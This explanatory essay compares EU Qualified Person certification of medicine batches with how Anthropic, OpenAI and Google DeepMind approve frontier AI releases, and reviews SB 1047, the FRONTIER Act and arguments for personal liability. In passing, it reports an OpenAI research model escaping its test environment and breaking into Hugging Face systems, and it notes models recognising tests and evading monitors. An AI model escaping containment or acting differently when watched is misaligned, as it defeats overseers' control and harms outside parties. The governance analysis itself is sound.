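# Personal liability for certifying the release of frontier AI models

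## How a medicine batch and an AI model are released today

In the European Union, a company may not sell a batch of medicine until a named professional has certified it, and that professional is personally responsible for the certification. Should one named person also have to sign off before a company releases a frontier AI model, and face personal consequences if that approval turns out to have been wrong? Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three leading developers, each have a procedure for approving releases, but none works like the one for medicines.

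A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what such systems can currently do. Legislators need something easier to measure than capability, so they usually set a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations in California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025 and 10²⁵ in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that general-purpose models above that threshold carry "systemic risk" and places extra duties on their providers.

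The developer is the company that trains the model and decides whether to release it. Release means making the model available to people outside the company through a chat application, through an interface that other firms build on, or by publishing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download. Internal use by the developer's own staff usually comes first. A model can do damage even if it is never released. In July 2026, an OpenAI research model that the company had no plans to release got out of its isolated test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

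Most leading developers publish a safety framework, a set of written rules for testing their models for severe risks and deciding what safeguards the models need. Anthropic published its first in September 2023. Such frameworks have since served as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the EU, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Now that those laws exist, some developers keep a second document for regulators alongside their voluntary framework. The practical difference, according to the technology site TensorFeed (2026), is that a company can rewrite a voluntary framework the night before a launch.

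### One batch of medicine

Long before a factory makes a batch of blood-pressure tablets, the company applies for a marketing authorisation, which is the regulator's approval of the medicine. The regulator studies the clinical trials and weighs the drug's benefits against its risks. The application also describes the ingredients, the manufacturing process, the sites, the tests and the limits within which each result must fall. For a tablet, those limits will include the amount of active ingredient, the level of impurities and the speed at which the tablet dissolves. Once the regulator grants the authorisation, this description binds the manufacturer.

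The factory needs its own licence. It makes the batch under good manufacturing practice, the EU's rules for running a medicines plant. Operators record each step as they carry it out, laboratory staff test samples against the specification, and anyone who notices a departure from the approved process writes it up for investigation.

The records then go to the Qualified Person. Under Article 48 of Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's basic law on medicines for human use, every licensed manufacturer must have at least one Qualified Person permanently at its disposal. Under Article 51, the Qualified Person must ensure that the manufacturer made and checked each batch in accordance with the law and the marketing authorisation, and then certify this in a register that inspectors can consult for at least five years. A batch from outside the EU normally needs a new laboratory analysis within the EU before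 it can be certified.

The working instructions for releasing a medicine batch are in Annex 16 of the EU guide to good manufacturing practice, which has had its present form since 2016. Staff check the manufacture and testing, then the Qualified Person certifies the batch, and only then does it move into saleable stock. Until it is certified, the batch stays in quarantine, either in a segregated area or behind a block in the stock system. The annex lists about twenty matters on which the Qualified Person must be satisfied, from supplier audits to staff training. No one person could verify all of them first-hand, so the Qualified Person may rely on colleagues and other sites if there are good grounds to trust the quality system behind their work, but may not delegate the certification itself.

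The Qualified Person has a little room for judgement. For example, if a mixing step ran longer than the authorised process allows, they may certify the batch only if the product meets its registered specifications and an investigation has established what went wrong and what effect it had.

The Qualified Person may also refuse to certify a batch, without a majority vote or management's consent, and the batch cannot lawfully go on sale without a certificate. A plant manager who disagrees can argue, or look for another Qualified Person willing to certify the batch, but cannot sign in place of a Qualified Person.

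The duty falls on the Qualified Person personally. Under Article 52, member states must enforce it through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and they may suspend a Qualified Person as soon as proceedings begin. National law can add criminal penalties. Under Annex 16, the company that holds the marketing authorisation still has ultimate responsibility for the medicine's safety, quality and efficacy over its lifetime.

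The EU is replacing Directive 2001/83/EC, which contains these rules. On 3 December 2026 it published a reform of its medicines law, consisting of Directive (EU) 2026/2649 and Regulation (EU) 2026/2648. Both enter into force on 23 December, but most of their provisions apply only from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from a European research network for children's medicines. The European Commission's April 2023 proposal for the new directive kept the Qualified Person and the certification of each batch, under different article numbers. The period up to 2028 gives member states time to adapt their national law, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*. Until the changeover, manufacturers continue to work under Articles 48 to 52 of the 2001 directive.

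### Who approves a model

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the California act provides for anything like a marketing authorisation for frontier models. Developers largely set their own rules for a release.

Anthropic's rules for releasing its Claude models are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July. The main document under the policy is the Risk Report, which assesses the catastrophic risks from the company's models, including help with biological weapons and sabotage by the models themselves. Anthropic's specialists carry out the assessments and draft the report. Colleagues look for weak methods and gaps in the evidence, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then receive the draft and the comments, decide whether the assessment is adequate, and settle any deployment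 plans that depend on it.

The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in choosing directors, learn of the decision afterwards. The one exception is when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk its competitors already create. The board and the trust must then both explicitly approve the report.

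Outside reviewers have a limited role. Anthropic commits to a full external review only when a report covers models that could automate AI research and its public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. The trust can also ask for a review. Reviewers get 30 days to comment, but the company does not yet promise to wait for their comments before the board and the trust consider the report. Within the company, at least 200 employees receive the unredacted text.

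Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each new model, so the report is not equivalent to a batch certificate. If the company releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. The nearest thing to a signature on a single release comes from the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff who is responsible for approving decisions to develop or deploy models on the basis of the risk assessments. The officer also interprets the policy, oversees its implementation, reviews major contracts and receives reports of possible breaches.

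The post has existed since the first version of the policy, but the policy does not name its holder. AI Productivity, a news site, reported at the time of the October 2024 revision that the role, with its duty to say no, had gone to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer.

The two approvers receive an argument rather than a sheet of results to compare with limits. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out numbered claims with degrees of confidence. Much of it concerns misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe and pervasive form of misalignment that nobody has detected. If they did, it thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm. The report lists several limitations, including that models may recognise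 when they are being tested more often than Anthropic's staff believe. In one section, Claude reviews the assessment.

Such calls have been getting harder. In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that the model had not, but added in its log of changes to the policy that ruling the threshold out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so as not to depend on that conclusion alone.

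The people who approve a release can also hold one back. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, CNN).

OpenAI draws a sharper line between those who advise and those who decide. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a summary of the company's voluntary framework, describes the process. Automated tests provide most of the measurements, and experts carry out slower "deep dives" to check that the tests measure the right things. The results go into a Capabilities Report, on whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, and a Safeguards Report, on how well the protections work. OpenAI uses two thresholds. A model with "High" capability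 could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm and needs sufficient safeguards during development as well.

Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's internal safety leaders. The group judges how much risk remains and makes a recommendation, such as releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening the safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, "OpenAI Leadership" makes the decision, which in the 2025 version means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

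OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that conditions had changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. A Qualified Person cannot adjust the requirements for a medicine batch because a competitor's tablets are substandard.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is meant for regulators and covers severe harm, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Part of the method resembles checking against a specification, since OpenAI compares test scores with levels it fixed beforehand. But the scores only inform the finding on whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI describes that finding as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If the company accepts the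 remaining risk, it records its reasoning and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. This record is the closest OpenAI comes to a release certificate, but the framework does not require anyone to sign it.

OpenAI tightened its requirements after the break-in at Hugging Face and described them in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. A model now passes through three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before each move, it needs a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. According to 日本時事新聞's summary of the document, the move from research to internal deployment is a large step because the model gains access to the internet and to the company's internal messages and source code. So before that step, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and how easily monitors can catch it when it does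 not. One test replays records of real coding work.

Before public release, OpenAI runs further evaluations and automated attacks on the safeguards, and outside parties test the most capable models. Staff also review the alerts that monitoring raised during internal use. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage but does not have to, and the board committee again has oversight.

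OpenAI's longer-term aim is the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) concerns training more than release. It argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI called full safety cases, which aviation and nuclear power already have, an aspiration. It expects that rigour to be hard to match when each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity.

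Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, works from one document, its Frontier Safety Framework, and TensorFeed lists no separate version for regulators. The framework is organised around "critical capability levels", points at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Under the February 2025 version, a model that had reached such a level could go on general release only after a corporate governance body had found its safety case adequate. The company named two councils at Google DeepMind and one at Google as examples of bodies that review its plans for dangerous capabilities. A committee gives the approval, and no single officer has a role like that of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer.

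### If the decision proves wrong

Any of these companies can dismiss an executive for poor judgement, and a disastrous release would permanently damage the career of whoever approved it. The published procedures add few personal consequences beyond these.

Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and at least one board member must receive any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer. If an investigation confirms a breach, Anthropic promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action". These measures cover only breaches of the policy, so they do not apply to an officer who follows every step in good faith and approves a model that then causes great harm. The outside reviewers Anthropic commissions about once a year would not catch the error either, because they check whether the company followed its procedures, not how its decisions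 turned out.

OpenAI expressly assigns legal responsibility to companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance with the California act, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for compliance with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. This is the closest OpenAI's framework for regulators comes to assigning responsibility to individuals, and it attaches no personal sanction to the directors' oversight.

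The Hugging Face incident gives some idea of how OpenAI responds as an organisation when its controls fail, although it did not involve a release. According to 日本時事新聞, the company investigated with help from the security firm CrowdStrike, while METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, published their own inquiry. OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning on its newest model for two weeks and rebuilt its internal research systems.

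None of the three developers' sign-offs itself creates personal legal liability, though recent laws and bills may require additional signatures. Executives are still subject to general law: one who lies to investors about a model can be prosecuted for fraud, and directors owe legal duties to their company. But an executive does not take on that liability by approving a release, whereas a Qualified Person becomes answerable for a batch by certifying it.

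## What proposals and laws ask a named person to sign

No law in California, New York, the European Union or China yet requires a named person to certify each release of a frontier model. Some laws and bills contain signature requirements that look similar, but the resemblance can be misleading because "personal certification" involves four separate choices. Lawmakers have to decide who signs, what the signer vouches for, when the signature is due, and what the penalty is if the statement is false or the judgement was bad.

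The Qualified Person's certificate for a batch of medicine answers all four questions. Changing any one answer changes what the signature can accomplish. An officer who signs every January cannot stop a June release by refusing to sign. An auditor can truthfully vouch that a report is complete even if the model it describes is dangerous. A penalty for lying gives an officer a reason to be honest, but it doesn't cover an honest officer who judged the risk carelessly.

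Two American bills have come closest to requiring a release certifier, a named individual who would have to sign before a developer released a frontier model. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually called SB 1047, would have made a senior officer of the developer sign, but the governor vetoed it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which has not become law, would rely on signatures from outside the company, mainly that of a partner in an independent verification organisation (IVO), a government-licensed private body that assesses how a developer manages risk.

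| Instrument | Who signs | What the signer vouches for | When it is due | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU medicines law, for comparison | Qualified Person | The batch meets the law and the marketing authorisation | Each batch, before sale | Suspension or professional discipline; criminal penalties in some countries |
| SB 1047, June 2024 draft: annual certificate | Chief technology officer or a more senior officer | The company complies with the bill's safety duties | Every year | Perjury |
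| SB 1047, June 2024 draft: post-training certificate | No signer specified | Compliance, and whether the model qualifies for an exemption | Up to 30 days after commercial or public use begins | Perjury |
| SB 1047 as passed, then vetoed | Chief technology officer or a more senior officer | The company complies with the bill's safety duties | Every year, and within 30 days of a model's first use or release | No new crime; existing law on false documents |
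| FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | Outside lead auditor | The results of the audit | Every year | None aimed at the signer |
| FRONTIER Act: IVO report | IVO's lead assessment partner | The report's accuracy, and the IVO's qualification, independence and compliance with the rules | At least every six months | None aimed at the signer; the IVO can lose its licence |
| California's 2025 act and New York's RAISE Act | Nobody | No personal statement; the company publishes a report | With each new model | Fines on the company |
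| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | A named person, on the provider's behalf | The system meets the act's requirements | Before the system goes on the market | Fines on the provider |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Nobody | No personal statement | Not applicable | Fines on the provider |
| China's algorithm rules | Nobody certifies a model; the company names a person responsible for algorithm security | No statement that a model is safe | On registration | Mainly fines and orders against the provider |

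### The officer's certificate in SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill was aimed at models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the bill, a developer first had to determine whether such a model had a "hazardous capability", such as helping someone make a weapon that causes mass casualties or enabling cyberattacks that do at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. A developer that could rule out such capabilities was exempt from most of the other duties. Otherwise, it had to keep the ability to shut the model down, write and follow a safety protocol, and send an annual certificate of compliance to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

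The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign the annual certificate. It had to cover the model's hazardous capabilities and the results of testing, and to assess the risk that the safety protocol would prove insufficient even if everyone followed it. The officer also had to certify compliance with duties that required judgement. One barred the developer from putting a model into commercial or public use while there remained "an unreasonable risk" that someone could use its hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm.

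An annual certificate could not have been a condition for releasing each model, but the drafts also required certificates for individual models. Under the California Legislature's draft of 8 April 2024, a developer that concluded before training that a model would have no hazardous capability had to send the division a certificate, under penalty of perjury, giving its reasons. A developer that could not conclude this in advance had to test the model after training and, if the tests cleared it, send a certificate with its reasons, test methods and results.

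The California Legislature's draft of 5 June required the post-training and annual certificates to be made under penalty of perjury, which the April clauses on those certificates had not. As worded, it also required the post-training certificate whatever the test results. But it lowered the standard of proof. Instead of having to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, as in April, a developer had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model had none. The draft added that this did not mean full or practical certainty.

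Neither draft required a named person to certify a specific model before its release. The annual certificate had a named officer but was not tied to a release date. The post-training certificate covered one model, but the clause did not specify who in the company should sign it, and the developer could send it up to 30 days after commercial or public use began. Certification that late would be a weak safeguard, as it would be if a Qualified Person certified tablets a month after patients had started taking them.

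### The argument over perjury

Much of the criticism focused on the word "perjury". Y Combinator, a start-up investor, warned in a June 2024 letter that software developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate how others would misuse their models. Wiener replied that perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so a good-faith mistake or a wrong prediction about a model would not qualify.

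Wiener was right on the central point. Under section 118 of California's Penal Code, a person commits perjury by wilfully stating as true something material that they know to be false. The sentence is two, three or four years. A chief technology officer who honestly believed the test results but turned out to be wrong about the model would not have committed perjury. Nor would harm caused by the model have been perjury, however severe, because the offence is making the false statement.

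The June draft also had a narrow rule for honest mistakes. A developer that wrongly exempted a model before training would still count as compliant if it made the error in good faith, reported it within 30 days of finishing training, and stopped operating the model until it met the full set of duties. The rule did not cover the annual or post-training certificate, so anyone who signed either could rely only on the general law of perjury.

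Section 125 of the Penal Code, part of that general law, gives the critics a better argument than the one they led with. It treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a knowing falsehood. An honest belief is still a defence, but a cautious lawyer would be unlikely to let an officer sign a flat statement that no unreasonable risk remained in a model whose abilities nobody fully understood. The officer would probably have signed a heavily qualified certificate instead. That is a real drawback of attaching a criminal penalty to a judgement about risk, though I would not call it jail for honest mistakes.

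On 15 August 2024 Wiener announced amendments that removed the penalty of perjury. Calvin explained the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill. The certificates became "statements of compliance", which developers would send to the state's Attorney General because the amendments also abolished the planned Frontier Model Division. The bill would create no new criminal liability, but an officer who lied could still be liable under existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency.

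Other amendments changed what the officer was vouching for, replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in American injury law. Under that standard, a developer must take the care that a reasonable person would take in its position. The state could seek civil penalties from a developer only if a violation caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. Calvin noted that outside auditors also became liable to civil penalties if they knowingly made material misrepresentations in an audit report.

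The text that both houses passed at the end of August still required the chief technology officer or a more senior officer to sign a statement every year, and also within 30 days of the developer's first using a covered model or making it available to the public. The statement had to describe how the signing officer had verified compliance, including the materials they had reviewed. The final version therefore did link a named officer to a single model, but the signature still came after the release.

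Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model would be used in a high-risk setting. He did not criticise the officer's signature in his veto message. The legislature had also approved a version of personal certification, so the veto is weak evidence that such certification is politically impossible.

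### The federal bill and its outside assessors

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. The draft already included IVOs, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The bill was introduced in July as H.R. 9925, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in September.

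Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, wanted the committee to take up the bill that month and to add rules on containing models after the break-in at Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act had not become law by the end of November.

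Its duties increase with the size of the company. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer. It is "large" if it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion and $10 billion.

The bill would require every frontier developer to publish a report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model, including the results of its catastrophic risk assessments. This report is the bill's closest equivalent to a batch record, but nobody has to sign it. The developer may not knowingly include anything false or misleading, though the bill excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The developer would pay any fines, which can reach $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately.

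The first signature the bill requires is on an annual audit of large and very large developers. An outside firm checks whether the company has substantially complied with its own safety framework, and the lead auditor signs to certify the results. The auditor must also assess whether the company has designated senior staff to carry out the framework and given them enough power to do it, but those staff do not have to sign anything. The bill also requires large developers to register a primary contact with the government to receive inquiries.

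Very large developers would also need an IVO, which would report on them at least every six months. Here the requirement for a personal signature is more detailed. The lead assessment partner, or an equivalent official, must certify four things:

- The report is accurate and omits no material information.
- The IVO was qualified to carry out the assessment.
- The IVO is free from conflicts of interest.
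- The assessment complied with the government's rules.

All four concern the quality of the assessment, so a partner could truthfully certify them even for a report that found the developer's safeguards badly inadequate.

After receiving the report, the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommended fixes. The IVO then has seven days to give an opinion, signed by the lead partner, on whether those actions are adequate to ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines by weighing a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk. This is the nearest thing in the FRONTIER Act to what a release certifier would do, because the partner personally signs a professional judgement about risk.

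The opinion concerns the company's response to a report and does not have to precede a release. A very large developer could release several models between reports. If the IVO learns of new information or unexpected capabilities that undermine an earlier finding, it must send a supplementary report within seven days, and the same exchange of fixes and signed opinions follows. The government can also order an extra assessment after an incident or a substantial modification. None of these provisions lets the lead partner block a launch. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may then suspend the model.

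### Who would pay for a bad assessment

The bill forbids an IVO to knowingly make a material misrepresentation or omission in a report or opinion, but the fines in that section apply only to developers. An IVO that breaks the rules can lose its licence. It can also lose it if models it verified turn out not to have been acceptably safe, unless it had spotted the problem, recommended adequate fixes and been ignored. The bill provides no separate sanction for the partner who signed, although general federal law already makes it a crime to knowingly lie to a government agency. The August version of SB 1047 was harsher on dishonest auditors, since it would have let the state seek civil penalties from them.

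People harmed by a model would find it very hard to sue the IVO. The FRONTIER Act makes a licensed IVO immune from claims for losses that result when a catastrophic risk materialises in a model it assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, so a company that lost a billion dollars in a cyberattack could not use it. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects suppliers of emergency medical products. It requires that the defendant acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without legal or factual justification, and in disregard of a known or obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh benefit. The plaintiff would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that met its obligations under the bill and the government's rules could not, as a matter of law, be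 found to have committed wilful misconduct.

An IVO that made an honest but careless assessment would therefore lose its licence at worst. The bill is less clear about whether the partner is personally protected. The immunity clause refers to "an IVO", which the bill defines as an organisation, and does not mention its partners or employees. The medical products law that the bill draws on for its definition of wilful misconduct does expressly protect officials, agents and employees. A court might well extend the immunity to the partner, since it would be strange to protect the firm but not the person who signed on its behalf.

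Executives at the developer face prison in only one part of the bill, which would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order restricting the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A person who wilfully broke such an order, or wilfully directed someone else to break it, could go to prison for up to ten years and be fined up to $1 million per violation. Because the offence is defying an order, an executive who approved a disastrous release before any order existed would not have committed it.

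The bill could also stop states from filling the gap. Section 9 would bar them from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting. The ban would probably cover a state law that made an officer file a signed safety statement, as SB 1047 would have, because it would count as a disclosure rule. It is less clear whether the ban would cover a requirement to sign a document that stays inside the company.

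That part may change. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), a summary that Trahan published on 19 November would let more protective state laws stand. States also face political pressure. Broadband Breakfast reported that in February the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill requiring developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and that the bill died in the Senate.

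### Laws that already apply to developers

After the veto, Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which became California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act in September 2025. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a company that breaks these rules or makes materially false statements about its risks. SB 53 does not require an officer's signature, which SB 1047 still required after its penalty of perjury was removed.

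New York, like California, does not require an individual to certify a model before release. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required a developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, and it banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. Its penalties apply to companies.

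The EU's AI Act requires a signature for high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, which are a different class of product from frontier models. Before putting such a system on the market, its provider must draw up a declaration of conformity that gives the signer's name and function and says on whose behalf they signed. The declaration is a conformity certificate, a signed statement that a product meets an existing written standard. It must also state that the provider issues it under its "sole responsibility", so legal responsibility stays with the provider, usually a company, rather than the person who signs. EU medicines law, by contrast, makes an individual, the Qualified Person, answer for each batch of tablets.

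The AI Act does not require a declaration of conformity for general-purpose models. Providers of the most capable models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Companies that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice also send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each such model, normally by the time they release it, and allocate responsibility for systemic risk within their management. They do not have to have one person certify the release. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

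Since March 2022, China has required companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion to register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Rules from 2023 extended this requirement to generative AI services with similar influence. A company that registers must name a person responsible for algorithm security, which gives officials a contact and gives the company a reason to fill the post. But both sets of rules place the main responsibility on the company providing the service, and neither requires the named person to certify that a particular model is safe.

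A manager could also become liable without signing anything. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, proposed a strict liability bill, under which an injured person would not have to prove fault. The bill's definition of a developer may be broad enough to include individual managers. If a court read it that way, a manager could owe damages for a harmful release even after taking every sensible precaution. A certifier's liability, by contrast, would normally depend on what they had signed and how carefully they had checked it.

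## The argument for making one person answerable

Lawmakers who want developers to be careful can already fine the company, which is simpler than finding an individual to sign. The case for a release certifier depends on showing that fines leave something undone and that a personal signature would do it. The argument has four premises:

1. So many people contribute to a decision in a large organisation that none of them feels responsible for it.
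2. Fines deter too little, either because they are small beside the company's revenue or because the possible harm is more than the company could pay.
3. Someone with personal exposure will make sure that bad news reaches them, and will have the standing to refuse.
4. The company cannot cancel the effect by paying that person to carry the risk.

*No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (Tsetis, 2026), published in the business magazine Fortune in October, makes a version of this case. Giorgos Tsetis co-founded Nutrafol, which sells hair-growth supplements. He writes that being legally responsible for a product people swallowed kept him awake at night, and he thinks that was a good thing. AI executives, he argues, stand to make billions from decisions that endanger everyone else, and a fine on the company is just another expense.

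He would reserve personal consequences for leaders who release a system they know is seriously risky, who severely underfund their safety teams or ignore their warnings, or who hide problems from regulators and the public. He leaves open whether the liability should be civil or criminal. None of this strictly requires a certificate, since a court could hold an executive liable for ignoring a warning without one. A certificate would mainly make it easier to prove what the executive knew.

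Tsetis discloses that he has invested in Anthropic, xAI, the computing company Positron AI, and Lila, which uses AI for scientific research. New liability could cost those companies money, so his argument does not obviously serve his financial interests, although he also expects liability to build the public trust that would help them succeed.

He overstates the gap when he writes that nothing yet holds the people at the top personally accountable in law. Bloomberg Government's *C-Suite's Rising Legal Exposure Demands Stronger Safeguards* (2025) described American executives' personal exposure as already growing under both Delaware company law and federal enforcement policy. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware court ruled that a company's officers, like its directors, have a duty of oversight. But they owe that duty to the company and its shareholders, so a stranger harmed by an AI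 model could not sue them for breaching it.

*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026), a preprint, objects instead that developers report on their own capabilities and safety tests with no outside check and no personal liability for misrepresentation. It compares this with American accounting before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and proposes four remedies modelled on that act: personal certification, independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls. It would also require developers to disclose features that make a model seem human, and forbid them to shift blame onto the AI by treating it as a legal person. Certification here is meant to prevent misleading statements, and would do less about an executive who reports every test result truthfully and then makes a reckless decision.

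### Many hands

The phrase "problem of many hands" comes from the political theorist Dennis Thompson. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) argued that when many officials contribute to a government decision in many ways, it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. This is a claim about how to assign blame, but people often confuse it with a claim about what the officials feel.

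The philosophers Braham and van Hees divide the problem further, into cases where nobody is responsible for the outcome and cases where several people are, each for a different feature of it. A bad frontier release would usually be the second kind, because one team will have chosen the training data, another tested whether the model could help with biological weapons, a third built the filters, and a committee read the reports.

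The evidence about feelings of responsibility comes mostly from psychology. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else could hear, 85% reported it before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening. But these students were strangers with no assigned duties, so the effect is probably weaker for someone with a job description, such as the head of testing at an AI company.

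Helen Nissenbaum applied the many-hands problem to computers in 1996 and named three other barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits all four for machine learning. Under the other three, developers can dismiss errors as unavoidable bugs, people can blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and software companies can own a product while disclaiming liability for it in their terms of service. Naming a signer would help with the many-hands problem and with the tendency to blame the computer, but the signer could still dismiss errors as unavoidable bugs.

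Another excuse is that if one person had not done it, someone else would have. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects this because it would also excuse every possible substitute, leaving nobody to blame. Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules both leave room for similar reasoning about competitors. A competitor's model can change how much extra harm a release would do, so the comparison has a place in the risk assessment, but it does not relieve the person who approves the release of responsibility.

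Thompson also accepts that even when investigators find everyone who made a mistake on an oil rig or in a bank, the disaster is far larger than anything those people can fairly answer for. He proposes appointing overseers in advance, with a duty to monitor how the organisation works and to change it or recommend changes. If they neglect that duty, it is clear whom to blame, even when many people caused the disaster.

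He contrasts this with the official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, whose members deliberately avoided singling out individuals. Their report's account of the management failures used phrases such as "Information was not shared", which gave reformers little idea whose job to redesign.

Thompson's overseers need independence to resist pressure, but they also need knowledge that people mostly acquire by working inside the organisation, which makes it hard to have both. A Responsible Scaling Officer who co-founded Anthropic, as Jared Kaplan did, presumably knows the company's models as well as anyone but is hardly independent of it. An outside assessor would be more independent but would know less.

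### When a fine is too small

Tsetis gives no figures for his claim that fines are often a fraction of turnover. Whether it is true of AI depends on the law. For a developer with $5 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.02% of turnover, while the EU's 3% would be $150 million. Under the FRONTIER Act's daily counting, a single violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million.

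Revenue is also the wrong measure to compare a fine against. A company has a reason to obey if the fine, multiplied by the chance of paying it, exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. A $1 million fine might well stop a developer from skipping a $50,000 test, but it would not stop one from launching a month early if that month were worth $100 million. Economists would base the penalty on the harm and raise it when offenders often escape. If a violation does $10 million of harm and courts penalize one offender in four, the penalty should be $40 million.

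No such adjustment works when the harm exceeds the company's assets. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed injurers who cannot pay in full for the damage they cause. In his model, an injurer chooses a level of care that costs x and leaves a probability p(x) of an accident with losses l. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)l, the cost of care plus the expected losses. But an injurer with assets of y, where y is less than l, can lose only y, so someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000.

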